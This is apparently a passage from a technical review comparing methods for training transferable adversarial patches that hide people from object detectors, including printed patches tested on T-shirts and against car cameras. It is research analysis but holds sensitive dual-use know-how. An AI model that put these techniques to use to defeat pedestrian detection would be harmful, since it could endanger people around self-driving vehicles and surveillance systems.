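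So min-max weighting seems to matter most when the surrogates are very different. The YOLOv2 figure needs some caution, however, because YOLOv2 may not have been entirely unseen. Tan and colleagues chose the speed of the weight updates by trying several values on this pair of surrogates, and they justify their choice partly by its good effect on YOLOv2.

The patches transferred less well in physical tests. Tan and colleagues printed them on T-shirts and extracted 160 images per patch from videos taken 2 to 4 metres away. The patch trained on the two YOLO models succeeded on 56.87% of images against YOLOv2, 30.62% against the held-out YOLOv4 and 15.62% against the held-out Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50. At 8 to 10 metres, none of the patches worked, even on YOLOv2.

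### When a large loss is only a matter of scale

Min-max weighting gives a detector too much weight when its loss is large only because of scale. *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* reports that, in attacks meant to produce a chosen wrong label, YOLOv3's loss was nearly 60 times as large as Faster R-CNN's. Min-max weighting with a small $\gamma$ would give YOLOv3 nearly all the weight even if the attack was already fooling it.

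The remedy in that paper is the opposite of min-max weighting. It gives surrogate $i$ the weight

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_j}{N L_i}$$

where $L_i$ is that surrogate's loss, so that all the weighted losses start out equal. For losses of 0.2 and 0.6, the weights are 2 and 0.67, and each weighted loss is 0.4. Scaled to add up to 1, they are 0.75 and 0.25, whereas min-max weighting gave 0.4 and 0.6 or even 0 and 1.

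The evidence for balancing comes from attacks that alter the whole image, changing each pixel by at most 10 on the 0 to 255 scale. With Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as surrogates, balancing raised attack success on Faster R-CNN from 27.9% to 71.1% and lowered it on YOLOv3 from 91.5% to 85.7%. Average success on five held-out detectors rose from 9.8% to 27.9%, while the number of surrogate passes per step stayed at two.

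When the attack could also adjust the weights using up to five queries to each target detector, average success rose to 48.7%. This is no longer pure transfer, but it suggests that the best weights differ between targets. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) makes the same argument for classifiers. It reports that many different sets of weights produce an image that fools every surrogate, but that such an image may still fail on an unseen model. Min-max weighting looks for a patch that fools all the surrogates, so it can't determine which of these solutions will transfer.

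### The Common Weakness Attack

Huanran Chen and colleagues took a different approach in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*. They started from what makes the loss low on a model the attacker has never seen. Near a low point, a model's loss surface is shaped roughly like a bowl. Let $p_i$ be the low point of model $i$ nearest to the attacked picture $x$, and let $H_i$, the matrix of second derivatives, describe how steeply the sides of the bowl rise. The expected loss over all possible models is then approximately

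$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L_i(p_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-p_i)^{\top} H_i\,(x-p_i)\Big]$$

The first part is the loss at the bottom of each bowl. Chen and colleagues thought there was little room to improve it, because earlier work had found that most low points of neural networks are about equally low. They therefore worked on the second part, for which they derived an upper bound:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-p_i)^{\top} H_i\,(x-p_i)\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert H_i\rVert\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x-p_i\rVert^2\big]$$

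The first term on the right measures how sharply the loss surfaces curve, and the second measures how far the picture is from each model's low point. An attack should transfer well if it finds a point where both terms are small, which Chen and colleagues call a common weakness.

The bound assumes that sharpness and distance are unrelated across models. Suppose one model has a sharpness of 1 and a squared distance of 1, and another has 9 and 9. The average of the two products is 41, but the product of the two averages is only 25, so the bound fails. If the distances are swapped, so that the sharper model is the nearer one, the average product is 9 and the bound holds. Chen and colleagues thought it reasonable to treat the two quantities as independent, but they did not derive this. The averages are also taken over all possible models, while an attacker can only reduce them on the surrogates.

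Each update of the attack has two stages. The optimiser first moves the patch a short way in the direction that raises the surrogates' average loss, then uses the gradient computed at that position to update the patch. The move raises the loss more around a steep-sided low point than around a flat one, so these gradients tend to lead to flatter regions. Researchers had already used this method, called sharpness-aware minimisation, to train networks.

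The second stage borrows its successive steps from Reptile. Starting at the displaced position, the optimiser takes a small step using only the first surrogate, then a step from the new position using only the second, and so on through the ensemble. It then updates the original patch in the direction of the end point. To see how this differs from averaging, take two surrogates with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ and a small step size $\beta$. The first step changes the gradient that the second surrogate gives, so the total movement is approximately

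$$-\beta(g_1+g_2) + \beta^2 H_2\, g_1$$

The first term is the update a loss ensemble would make. Averaged over both possible orders of the surrogates, the second term is $\beta^2/2$ times the gradient of $g_1\cdot g_2$. This dot product is largest when the two gradients are long and point the same way. The successive steps therefore push the patch towards places where a change that helps against one surrogate also helps against the other.

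Chen and colleagues also divide each surrogate's gradient by its length, so that the sharpness stage and the successive steps work together. As a side effect, a surrogate with long gradients can no longer dominate the ensemble.

With $n$ surrogates, each update takes $2n$ surrogate passes ($n$ per stage), twice as many as a loss ensemble needs. The passes in the second stage have to run one after another.

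For faint perturbations on classifiers, the extra computation does not seem to explain the gain. Chen and colleagues found that their attack with five steps beat the other methods at every number of steps they tried. Against the held-out transformer ViT-B/16, the successive steps alone raised success by almost 30 points over a standard attack with momentum. Only one of the six surrogates resembled ViT-B/16, and they think that the other five outweigh such a surrogate in an ordinary ensemble.

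### The patch results without the surrogates

Chen and colleagues also trained universal patches on YOLOv3 and YOLOv5, using INRIA images and the learning rate and other settings of T-SEA's enhanced baseline. They report an average mAP of 9.85 over eight detectors, including both surrogates. The last column of the table averages only the other six.

| Patch | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3-tiny | YOLOv4 | YOLOv4-tiny | Faster R-CNN | SSD | Average of last six |
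|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 only | 12.35 | 69.21 | 54.63 | 53.99 | 58.20 | 53.38 | 50.81 | 58.13 | 54.9 |
| YOLOv5 only | 34.17 | 7.98 | 30.45 | 33.26 | 53.55 | 54.54 | 37.87 | 37.00 | 41.1 |
| Both, loss ensemble | 8.08 | 19.21 | 25.84 | 38.50 | 47.22 | 43.50 | 34.41 | 35.04 | 37.4 |
| Both, Common Weakness Attack | 2.32 | 2.06 | 6.59 | 8.44 | 11.07 | 8.33 | 14.41 | 25.56 | 12.4 |

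The plain average gained less than 4 points over the patch trained on YOLOv5 alone, but needed twice as many surrogate passes. It also weakened the attack on YOLOv5, whose mAP rose from 7.98 to 19.21. On YOLOv3, the averaged patch was stronger than the patch trained on YOLOv3 alone. These scores seem inconsistent with the impression, based on how the patches look, that the averaged patch relied almost entirely on YOLOv5.

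The Common Weakness Attack beat the plain average by 25 points on the six held-out detectors. It also beat each single-surrogate patch on that patch's own detector, scoring 2.32 against 12.35 and 2.06 against 7.98 (lower is better). Chen and colleagues conclude that their method also improves transfer between pictures. Another possible reason is that the ordinary patches had not finished optimising, in which case part of the gain would come from a better search for the same kind of patch. The patch experiment did not include a loss ensemble with four passes per update or one with gradients of equal length, so it can't separate the effects of flatter regions, agreement between gradients, balance and additional computation.

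T-SEA, trained on YOLOv5 alone, averages about 20.1 on the same six detectors. The Common Weakness Attack is about 8 points better, but it uses two detectors and four surrogate passes per update, while T-SEA uses one detector and one pass. The test pictures and many of the settings match, but the figures come from separate experiments, and Chen and colleagues did not include T-SEA in their table.

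The baseline row in T-SEA's ablation is probably mislabelled, but the patch that Chen and colleagues trained on YOLOv5 alone suggests a starting score. They used the enhanced baseline's settings, and their patch averages 40.1 on the seven detectors in T-SEA's held-out average. If Huang and colleagues started from about the same score, cutout gained about 8 points by itself, ShakeDrop and image augmentation gained almost nothing, and all three together gained about 20. T-SEA's random variation would then be much more useful on YOLOv5 than on YOLOv2, where it gained 7 points.

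A different choice of surrogate reverses the ranking of T-SEA and the Common Weakness Attack. On the five detectors held out for both methods (YOLOv3-tiny, YOLOv4, YOLOv4-tiny, Faster R-CNN and SSD), T-SEA trained on YOLOv2 averages 10.6 and the Common Weakness Attack averages 13.6, where lower is better. T-SEA also uses a quarter of the surrogate passes for the same number of updates. The Common Weakness Attack is clearly a better way to combine YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 than averaging, but T-SEA did slightly better with YOLOv2 alone.

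### AdvAD

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* presents AdvAD, an attack designed for the detectors in self-driving cars that combines an ensemble with several of T-SEA's techniques. The patch was trained on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN using INRIA images, with random flips, crops and rotations and with cutout on the patch. It was tested on COCO and Pascal VOC, so the results also involve a change of dataset. Of the three detectors tested, only SSD was not used in training.

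| Patch | YOLOv5, COCO | Faster R-CNN, COCO | SSD, COCO | SSD, VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey control | 58.89 | 46.95 | 56.89 | 49.30 |
| AdvPatch, trained on YOLOv5 | 25.24 | 33.57 | 37.47 | 28.84 |
| T-SEA, trained on YOLOv5 | 28.22 | 34.41 | 40.06 | 32.78 |
| AdvAD | 23.61 | 29.27 | 32.08 | 26.31 |

On SSD, AdvAD beats AdvPatch by 5.4 points on COCO and 2.5 on VOC. The comparison on Faster R-CNN is less informative because AdvAD was trained on that detector and the other two patches were not. T-SEA does worse than AdvPatch throughout, whereas Huang and colleagues found the reverse with YOLOv5 as the surrogate. Differences in training settings could explain the discrepancy.

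AdvAD adjusts its surrogate weights during training, supposedly to stop detectors with large losses from dominating. At each step, the published rule subtracts a small multiple of each surrogate's loss from its weight, then rescales the weights, so weight keeps shifting away from the detector with the larger loss. The ablation suggests that this adjustment hardly matters, since removing it raises mAP on COCO by only 0.29 on YOLOv5, 0.39 on Faster R-CNN and 0.10 on SSD.

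The other ablations give mixed results on SSD, the held-out detector. Removing cutout raises the score on SSD by about 1 point, so cutout helps transfer slightly. Removing the part of the loss that attacks the predicted class lowers the score on SSD from 32.08 to 30.29, so the patch transfers better without it, although this part improves the attack on the surrogate Faster R-CNN by 5 points. The smoothness penalty improves the attack on Faster R-CNN by 8.5 points but makes almost no difference on SSD. An average over all three detectors does not show that two of the four components help mainly on a surrogate.

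AdvAD's developers also tried other combinations of the three detectors. The table gives mAP on COCO, with a dagger for each surrogate.

| Surrogates | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 + SSD | 33.09† | 33.87 | 21.00† |
| Faster R-CNN + SSD | 28.15 | 28.30† | 29.03† |
| YOLOv5 + Faster R-CNN | 23.61† | 29.27† | 32.08 |
| All three | 22.91† | 29.40† | 30.65† |

The patch trained on Faster R-CNN and SSD attacked YOLOv5 more effectively than the patch trained on YOLOv5 and SSD. Adding SSD as a third surrogate improved the attack on SSD by only 1.4 points, although the patch trained on YOLOv5 and SSD reached 21.00 on SSD. Faster R-CNN seems to outweigh SSD in the three-model ensemble, so the adaptive weights did not balance it. The developers kept two surrogates because the third took much more computation. With all three detectors used as surrogates, none was left to test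 whether the third improved transfer.

### Returns to adding surrogates

The patch studies use two or three detectors, too few to show how transfer grows with the size of an ensemble. The best evidence on that comes from classifiers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, collected 64 public classifiers, drew random groups of 1 to 64 from them and attacked seven held-out models. They made targeted attacks on 100 pictures, with changes of at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. With $T$ surrogates, the success rate followed

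$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log T + C$$

The constant $C$ depends on the target label and the settings. The slope $\alpha$ was the same for held-out models with the same architecture. Each doubling of the ensemble adds the same number of points, so each extra surrogate helps less than the one before. For example, if each doubling added 5 points, going from one surrogate to two would gain 5 points with one more network, while going from 32 to 64 would need 32 more networks for the same gain. The rule must eventually break down, because success cannot exceed 100%.

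Liu and colleagues report total gains of more than 30 points on ordinary classifiers, more than 20 on adversarially trained ones, and more than 70 on a defence that removes perturbations with a denoising network. With a group of image encoders as surrogates, the attacks also succeeded over 90% of the time on GPT-4o.

How the surrogates are combined matters more as the ensemble grows. When Liu and colleagues averaged the gradients of up to 30 classifiers in a standard attack with momentum, the gradients increasingly cancelled out, until their average was close to zero and the attack stopped making progress. Even 30 gradients at right angles to each other, each of length 1, would have an average with a length of only 0.18. The steps of the Common Weakness Attack avoided this problem, and Liu and colleagues used them for their main results, together with another technique for varying the input.

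As theoretical motivation, they also showed that if the surrogates are independent draws from one distribution of models, the gap between the attack's expected loss and the best possible loss shrinks in proportion to $1/T$. Public classifiers don't meet that condition, and Liu and colleagues say the theorem does not directly explain their measurements, to which they fitted the logarithmic rule.

The experiments use faint changes computed for one picture at a time, so they don't cover universal patches or object detectors. With few surrogates, success varied widely depending on which models were in the group, and the rule described only the average. Patch studies with two or three detectors fall in that range, which may be why adding Faster R-CNN to DOEPatch's two YOLO models made the patch worse on the held-out YOLOv4.

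Testing the rule on patches would take a lot of computation. With 64 surrogates, the Common Weakness Attack needs 128 passes per update, or at least 5,120 passes for one picture at 40 updates. A universal patch trained on T-SEA's schedule of up to 77,000 updates would need almost 10 million passes.

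## Surrogate choice and newer architectures, 2024 to 2026

An attacker who cannot run dozens of surrogates can still choose which one to train on. On INRIA, T-SEA's held-out averages differed by almost 39 points between surrogates, more than the method's gain of about 21 points over AdvPatch. Most of the detectors in those tests date from 2020 or earlier. Since 2024, several groups have trained patches on later detectors or tested patches against them, and their results give some idea of whether the earlier gains have lasted.

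### 28 detectors as surrogates and targets

Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024), in *Network Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-Time Object Detection*, used INRIA images to train ten patches on each of 28 detectors, with one surrogate at a time. They pasted the patches onto people in the INRIA and COCO test sets and tested them on all 28 detectors. The detectors are versions of YOLOv7, YOLOv8, YOLOv9, YOLOv10 and YOLO-NAS, plus the transformer-based RT-DETR.

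They followed the AdvPatch recipe with a different loss for each family. YOLOv7 still has an objectness score, so they lowered its maximum. For the later detectors, which have none, they lowered the highest class score instead. YOLOv10 has two sets of outputs, so they added the maxima of both. They took all these scores before the sigmoid, which maps raw scores to between 0 and 1, because at a confidence of 0.99 it would shrink the gradient to about a hundredth of its size. Thys and colleagues had expected patches that lower a class score to transfer poorly, but the class-score patches from YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 transferred best.

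Within a family, patches trained on larger networks usually transferred better. Size predicted transfer less reliably across families, and Bayer and colleagues name the large YOLOv7-E6E as an exception. The worst surrogates were YOLO-NAS, RT-DETR and the two smallest versions of YOLOv8. The larger YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 networks were also the hardest to attack with patches from other families. Bayer and colleagues present the matrix as a heatmap without numbers, so it shows how the results rank but not how large the differences are.

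A surrogate can do badly in this transfer test simply because the optimiser never found a strong patch on it. This seems to have happened with YOLO-NAS and RT-DETR, since patches from almost every other family hurt each of them more than its own patches did. Bayer and colleagues used one schedule for all 28 detectors, with 100 rounds and a learning rate that fell tenfold every 25 rounds. In T-SEA, a new schedule and patch size had improved AdvPatch by almost 20 points, so the ranking of surrogates may partly reflect how well this schedule suited each detector.

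All 28 detectors also used official weights trained on COCO. Bayer and colleagues cite experiments by Staff and colleagues, who found that attacks transfer better between detectors the more their training data overlap. A detector trained on a company's own pictures would therefore probably be harder to fool than the matrix suggests.

The patches' sides were 0.75 times the shorter side of the person's box, so a patch covered 22.5% of a box 2.5 times as tall as it is wide. Bayer and colleagues used noise and several shades of grey as controls. Noise had a negligible effect on INRIA and a much larger one on COCO, where the optimised patches also did more damage. Bayer and colleagues took the COCO result as evidence that the patches work on new pictures, but some of the extra damage must come from covering people.

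All the networks were especially sensitive to mid-grey. Bayer and colleagues suspect that this is a side effect of training, because detector developers often use that shade to pad images and fill gaps between them. If so, mid-grey is a poor control for modern detectors, and subtracting its effect would understate the strength of an optimised pattern.

### A loss and a padding step for driving scenes

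Unlike Bayer and colleagues, who kept the method fixed and varied the surrogate, Cao and colleagues changed the method and tried it on eight surrogates, all older detectors. They wanted patches trained on INRIA to work on car-camera images, which are at least 1,200 pixels wide and in which people appear small.

Their method, P3A, keeps T-SEA's image augmentation, ShakeDrop and cutout, but replaces its loss with

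$$L = \frac{1}{N_b}\sum_{i=1}^{N_b}\ \max_{j \in \text{top } 10}\big[\,o_j \, s_j \, \text{IoU}(b_j, b^{*})\,\big]$$

Here $N_b$ is the number of pictures in the batch, $o_j$ and $s_j$ are the objectness and "person" scores of candidate box $b_j$, and $b^{*}$ is the largest person box in picture $i$. The maximum is taken over the ten candidates with the highest $o_j s_j$. Suppose one candidate has a confidence of 0.9 and overlaps the person by 0.3, and another has a confidence of 0.6 and an overlap of 0.8. A loss based on confidence alone targets the first. The products of confidence and overlap are 0.27 and 0.48, so P3A targets the second, which marks the person more accurately.

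When Cao and colleagues minimised only the overlap, it fell to around 0.6, but the confidence stayed high and the detector still found the person.

The second change is that, with probability 0.5, P3A pads a training picture with empty space to 1,920 pixels square before pasting in the patch. If the detector then shrinks the picture to its usual input size, a person from a 640-pixel picture appears at a third of their former width, roughly the size of people in driving scenes. Enlarging the picture would not have this effect, because the person would grow with it.

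Cao and colleagues chose the probability by trying values from 0 to 1 with Faster R-CNN as the surrogate. Transfer generally improved as the probability rose, but became erratic near 1, where the patch rarely trains on ordinary pictures. They found that 0.5 worked best overall, but they seem to have judged this by the same kind of transfer tests they report, which may slightly overstate how well the method works. Their main comparisons change the loss and the padding together, and all four losses in their ablation include overlap, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributes.

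The table shows results for patches trained on YOLOv2, averaged over seven held-out older-generation detectors and eight datasets, seven of which show driving scenes. Cao and colleagues defined the strict success rate, which does not count a partly marked person as hidden.

| Patch | mAP (lower is stronger) | Strict success rate (higher is stronger) |
|---|---|---|
| Random control | 83.7 | 20.4 |
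| AdvPatch | 78.5 | 26.1 |
| T-SEA | 50.1 | 35.3 |
| P3A | 35.3 | 45.7 |

AdvPatch is only 5 points better than random noise here, so it weakens much more on driving scenes than Huang and colleagues saw on COCO. T-SEA keeps a clear lead over AdvPatch, but the lead is smaller by the strict measure. On Faster R-CNN, T-SEA's strict success rate was 26.0%, against 23.1% for the random patch, although mAP was 29 points lower than with the random patch. T-SEA therefore mostly damaged that detector's boxes and made very few people disappear.

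Cao and colleagues also drove a car at about 7 km/h towards a person holding each printed patch. P3A hid the person for 2.30 seconds without a break, compared with 0.30 for T-SEA and 0.40 for AdvPatch. The test used one person on one road, so these times are mainly illustrative.

### RT-DETRv2, YOLOv8 and YOLO11

Cao and colleagues tested the same patches on three newer detectors. The table gives mAP, first with YOLOv2 as the surrogate and then averaged over all eight surrogates.

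| Target | T-SEA, YOLOv2 | P3A, YOLOv2 | T-SEA, average of eight | P3A, average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETRv2 | 49.9 | 29.9 | 58.3 | 50.0 |
| YOLOv8 | 61.8 | 53.1 | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| YOLO11 | 54.7 | 44.5 | 56.8 | 50.2 |

P3A beat T-SEA in 23 of the 24 pairs of a surrogate and a new target. With YOLOv2 as the surrogate, its average lead was 13 points on the new detectors and 15 on the older ones, so most of the gain from the technique carries over to the new detectors. Both patches are 5 to 7 points weaker on the new detectors than on the older ones.

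RT-DETRv2, the transformer, was easier to attack than YOLOv8, even though every surrogate was a convolutional network. This differs from the pattern in classifiers, where Kumar and Agarwal found that patches from convolutional networks almost entirely failed on transformers. However, Cao and colleagues ran the random patch only against the older detectors, so some of the difference between RT-DETRv2 and YOLOv8 may come from how well each detects a partly covered person.

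### Better technique or a better surrogate

Cao and colleagues trained both methods on eight surrogates, so we can directly compare the effect of changing the method with that of changing the surrogate. Every score below is the average mAP on seven held-out detectors.

| Surrogate | INRIA, T-SEA (Huang and colleagues) | INRIA, T-SEA (rerun) | INRIA, P3A | Driving scenes, T-SEA (rerun) | Driving scenes, P3A |
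|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 9.2 | 31.6 | 21.0 | 52.2 | 37.4 |
| YOLOv3 | 40.3 | 53.9 | 23.5 | 52.3 | 44.0 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 47.9 | 59.6 | 51.9 | 51.7 | 43.1 |
| YOLOv4 | 14.2 | 24.6 | 22.4 | 48.0 | 45.8 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 42.4 | 57.7 | 56.6 | 52.3 | 44.0 |
| YOLOv5 | 19.6 | 55.7 | 34.2 | 57.0 | 47.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 10.9 | 66.6 | 25.1 | 56.3 | 42.4 |
| SSD | 19.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 43.4 | 38.3 |

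The choice of surrogate seems to matter at least as much as the technique. On INRIA, replacing T-SEA with P3A gained 15 points on average, while the best and worst surrogates for T-SEA were 42 points apart. On driving scenes, changing the method gained 9 points and the surrogates differed by 14. Each average leaves out a different detector, so small differences between rows mean little.

The best surrogate is hard to identify in advance. SSD was the second-worst surrogate for T-SEA on INRIA but the best on driving scenes, where T-SEA trained on SSD was stronger than P3A trained on four of the other seven detectors. The advantage of larger networks also depended on the images. YOLOv4 beat YOLOv4-tiny by 33 points on INRIA but by only 4 on driving scenes, and with P3A the tiny version was slightly better. Bayer and colleagues tested only on INRIA and COCO, so their advice to prefer larger surrogates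 may not hold where people are small. Choosing the right surrogate helps an attacker more than using P3A, but P3A helped with all eight surrogates.

The table also shows a large gap between T-SEA's original results and a rerun on the same INRIA test set. T-SEA averages 25.5 over the eight surrogates in Huang and colleagues' results and 51.8 in Cao and colleagues' rerun. The rerun scored 31.6 with YOLOv2 as the surrogate, but the gap is much wider with Faster R-CNN, where the rerun scored 66.6 and the original 10.9. Both groups used the detector's own boxes on clean pictures as ground truth, so that can't explain the difference. Cao and colleagues say they kept T-SEA's other settings, which should include patch size, so the cause may lie in the detectors' code or weights. P3A beats the rerun of T-SEA on every surrogate, but it beats the original scores only on YOLOv3.

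### TriPatch

TriPatch, the method in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, also attacks the boxes as well as the confidence. One term of its loss lowers the confidence of the person candidates, and a second lowers their overlap with the true boxes. The third aims at the clean-up step, non-maximum suppression:

$$L_{nms} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{P}} \log\big(1+e^{\,\text{IoU}_{ij}-\tau}\big)\, c_i\, c_j$$

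Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of pairs among the most confident boxes, $c_i$ and $c_j$ are their confidences, $\text{IoU}_{ij}$ is the overlap between them, and $\tau$ is the overlap above which the clean-up step removes a box, typically 0.5. TriPatch's developers expect this term to make the boxes suppress each other, but the formula appears to do the opposite. With the confidences fixed, two boxes that overlap by 0.8 contribute 0.85 and two that overlap by 0.2 contribute 0.55, so the optimiser pushes boxes apart, which lets them survive the clean-up. The likely result is the fragmented detections that Cao and colleagues warned about.

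The developers trained a patch on each of eight detectors, including YOLOv8 and YOLOv9, and tested each patch on all eight. Their matrix labels the columns as surrogates, but their description of it treats the rows as surrogates. The table therefore gives each surrogate's average mAP on the seven other detectors, on INRIA, under both readings.

| Surrogate | If columns are surrogates | If rows are surrogates |
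|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 0.4 | 19.5 |
| YOLOv3 | 12.5 | 16.7 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 7.2 | 15.6 |
| YOLOv4 | 31.7 | 13.2 |
| YOLOv5 | 7.7 | 18.7 |
| YOLOv8 | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| YOLOv9 | 20.0 | 15.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 35.5 | 14.4 |

The choice of surrogate makes a difference of 35 points under the first reading and about 6 under the second. The second is more believable, because under the first a patch trained on YOLOv2 would leave no other detector with an mAP above 1.15 and would hurt YOLOv4 more than YOLOv2 itself. Under the second, YOLOv2 is an easy target and Faster R-CNN a hard one, while the newer YOLOv8 and YOLOv9 are no better as surrogates than the older detectors and are easier targets than YOLOv4. Neither reading gives a reason to prefer larger networks, since YOLOv3-tiny does slightly better than YOLOv3 in both.

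TriPatch's developers report no control patch and do not state the patch's size relative to the person, so its scores cannot be adjusted for the effect of covering the person or compared with P3A's. The scores on held-out detectors average 16.4 on INRIA and 10.5 on COCO, yet the developers describe the attack as stronger on INRIA.

Their comparison with T-SEA does not test transfer. TriPatch's scores come from testing patches on the surrogates they were trained on, and AdvPatch's scores on YOLOv2 to YOLOv5 match the white-box results that Huang and colleagues published. T-SEA's scores on YOLOv8 and YOLOv9 are therefore probably white-box too, in which case they are not evidence that T-SEA transfers to those detectors.

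The ablation has the same limitation. Removing any one of the three loss terms weakened the attack on YOLOv5 with INRIA, which supports using all three against that detector. It doesn't show that they help against other detectors, and in AdvAD one loss term strengthened the attack on a surrogate but weakened transfer.

### Hardening the surrogate

An attacker can also change the surrogate itself. Bayer and his three co-authors, with a fifth colleague, tried this in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, using YOLOv10b. They repeated three steps:

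1. Train a patch on the current detector.
2. Retrain the detector on COCO, with the patch pasted onto each person with a probability of 0.25.
3. Train a new patch on the hardened detector.

A patch trained on the ordinary detector is first-order, one trained after the detector has been hardened once is second-order, and so on up to sixth-order. The group then tested all the patches on 21 detectors from YOLOv9 to YOLOv12, none of which had been trained against patches.

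The outcome depended on which patches were used to harden the detector in each round. When each round included all the earlier patches, later patches tended to transfer better, though the improvement was uneven from one order to the next. When each round included only the newest patches, second-order patches were clearly stronger than first-order ones, but later ones lost strength, and the loss was steep with three patches per round instead of one. The researchers suggest that this decline occurs because, after many rounds, the detector no longer processes images the way an ordinary one does. The initial gain may occur because hardening removes the easiest weaknesses and forces the patch to exploit others that ordinary detectors share.

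With all earlier patches included, three patches per round gave a lower AP than one patch per round at the third, fourth and sixth orders. A lower AP means the patches were stronger, although the group describes this as a decline in the patches.

Hardening a detector takes far more computation than training a patch. One round of hardening runs for 100 epochs on the COCO training set of about 118,000 images, or roughly 1.5 million surrogate passes in batches of eight. Training a patch for 150 epochs on INRIA takes about 11,500. An attacker can reuse the hardened detector for any number of patches, but the group did not test whether an ordinary ensemble would have made better use of the same computation.

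The control was a set of grey patches at 11 levels, which lowered the ordinary YOLOv10b's AP from 0.59 to 0.52 on COCO's validation images. The patches in the main test are half as long as the box's shorter side, so they have less than half the area of those in the 28-detector matrix. Only about half of the people carry a patch, so even a perfect patch would leave the detector many people to find. The size of the drops therefore can't be compared with the earlier matrix, even though the two studies share a surrogate family and a dataset. All 21 targets are YOLO models, and the four families they come from have 21 standard versions in total, including YOLOv10b. The targets therefore probably include the surrogate used to train the first-order patches, which would make the gain from hardening look slightly smaller than it is.

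Patch area and placement can matter as much as any of these factors. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) trained camouflage made of coloured polygons on YOLOv10b, chosen because of the 28-detector results. When pasted as a square onto people in COCO pictures, the optimised pattern lowered AP by only 0.02 to 0.06 more than an unoptimised control in the same colours. When it covered the clothing of computer-generated people, the average drop across models from YOLOv9 to YOLOv12 was about 0.37. The second test also used different training pictures, but patterns trained for one test and used in the other gained at most 0.08, so the pattern apparently has to be trained for the way a person will wear it.

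### The 2025 defence benchmark

Most of the reruns above come from groups with a rival method. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) had no attack of their own to promote in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They collected 13 patch attacks and 11 detectors to test defences, and produced 94 patches and 94,000 images from the INRIA and COCO test sets. But they deliberately tested under white-box conditions, the worst case for a defence, so their results can't rank the attacks by transfer.

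Zheng and colleagues also measured how strong the attacks are without any defence. AdvPatch left an average AP of 33.89 and T-SEA 36.57. TC-EGA, a repeating clothing texture, left 44.41, and two methods that use image generators to make natural-looking patches left 71.23 (DM-NAP) and 73.48 (GNAP). T-SEA is slightly weaker than AdvPatch here, whereas Huang and colleagues found it stronger on all eight of their surrogates, with an average of 3.2 against 11.5 for AdvPatch. The two studies used different detectors and test pictures. However, in a separate test with a single T-SEA patch, Zheng and colleagues measured an AP of 32.20 on YOLOv3 and 43.67 on Faster R-CNN, where Huang and colleagues had 5.76 and 3.08. Zheng and colleagues restricted the patches in that test to suit defences with mathematical guarantees, which may account for some of the gap.

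Running all 13 attacks on all 11 detectors would produce at least 143 patches, but the benchmark has 94, so the averages for different attacks may cover different detectors. The main results also lack a control patch, so the scores for the natural-looking patches could come mostly from covering people.

Deformable DETR, a transformer like RT-DETR, had the lowest AP of the 11 detectors, at 4.56, and YOLOv7 had the highest, at 65.14. Attackers can evidently train very strong patches on at least one transformer detector. This makes it more likely that RT-DETR was such a poor surrogate in Bayer and colleagues' matrix because of how its patches were trained.

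Zheng and colleagues have released their dataset. Testing each of the 94 patches on the ten detectors it was not trained on would take 940 evaluations and no new training. The results would provide the first ranking of these attacks by transfer from a group without a competing method of its own.
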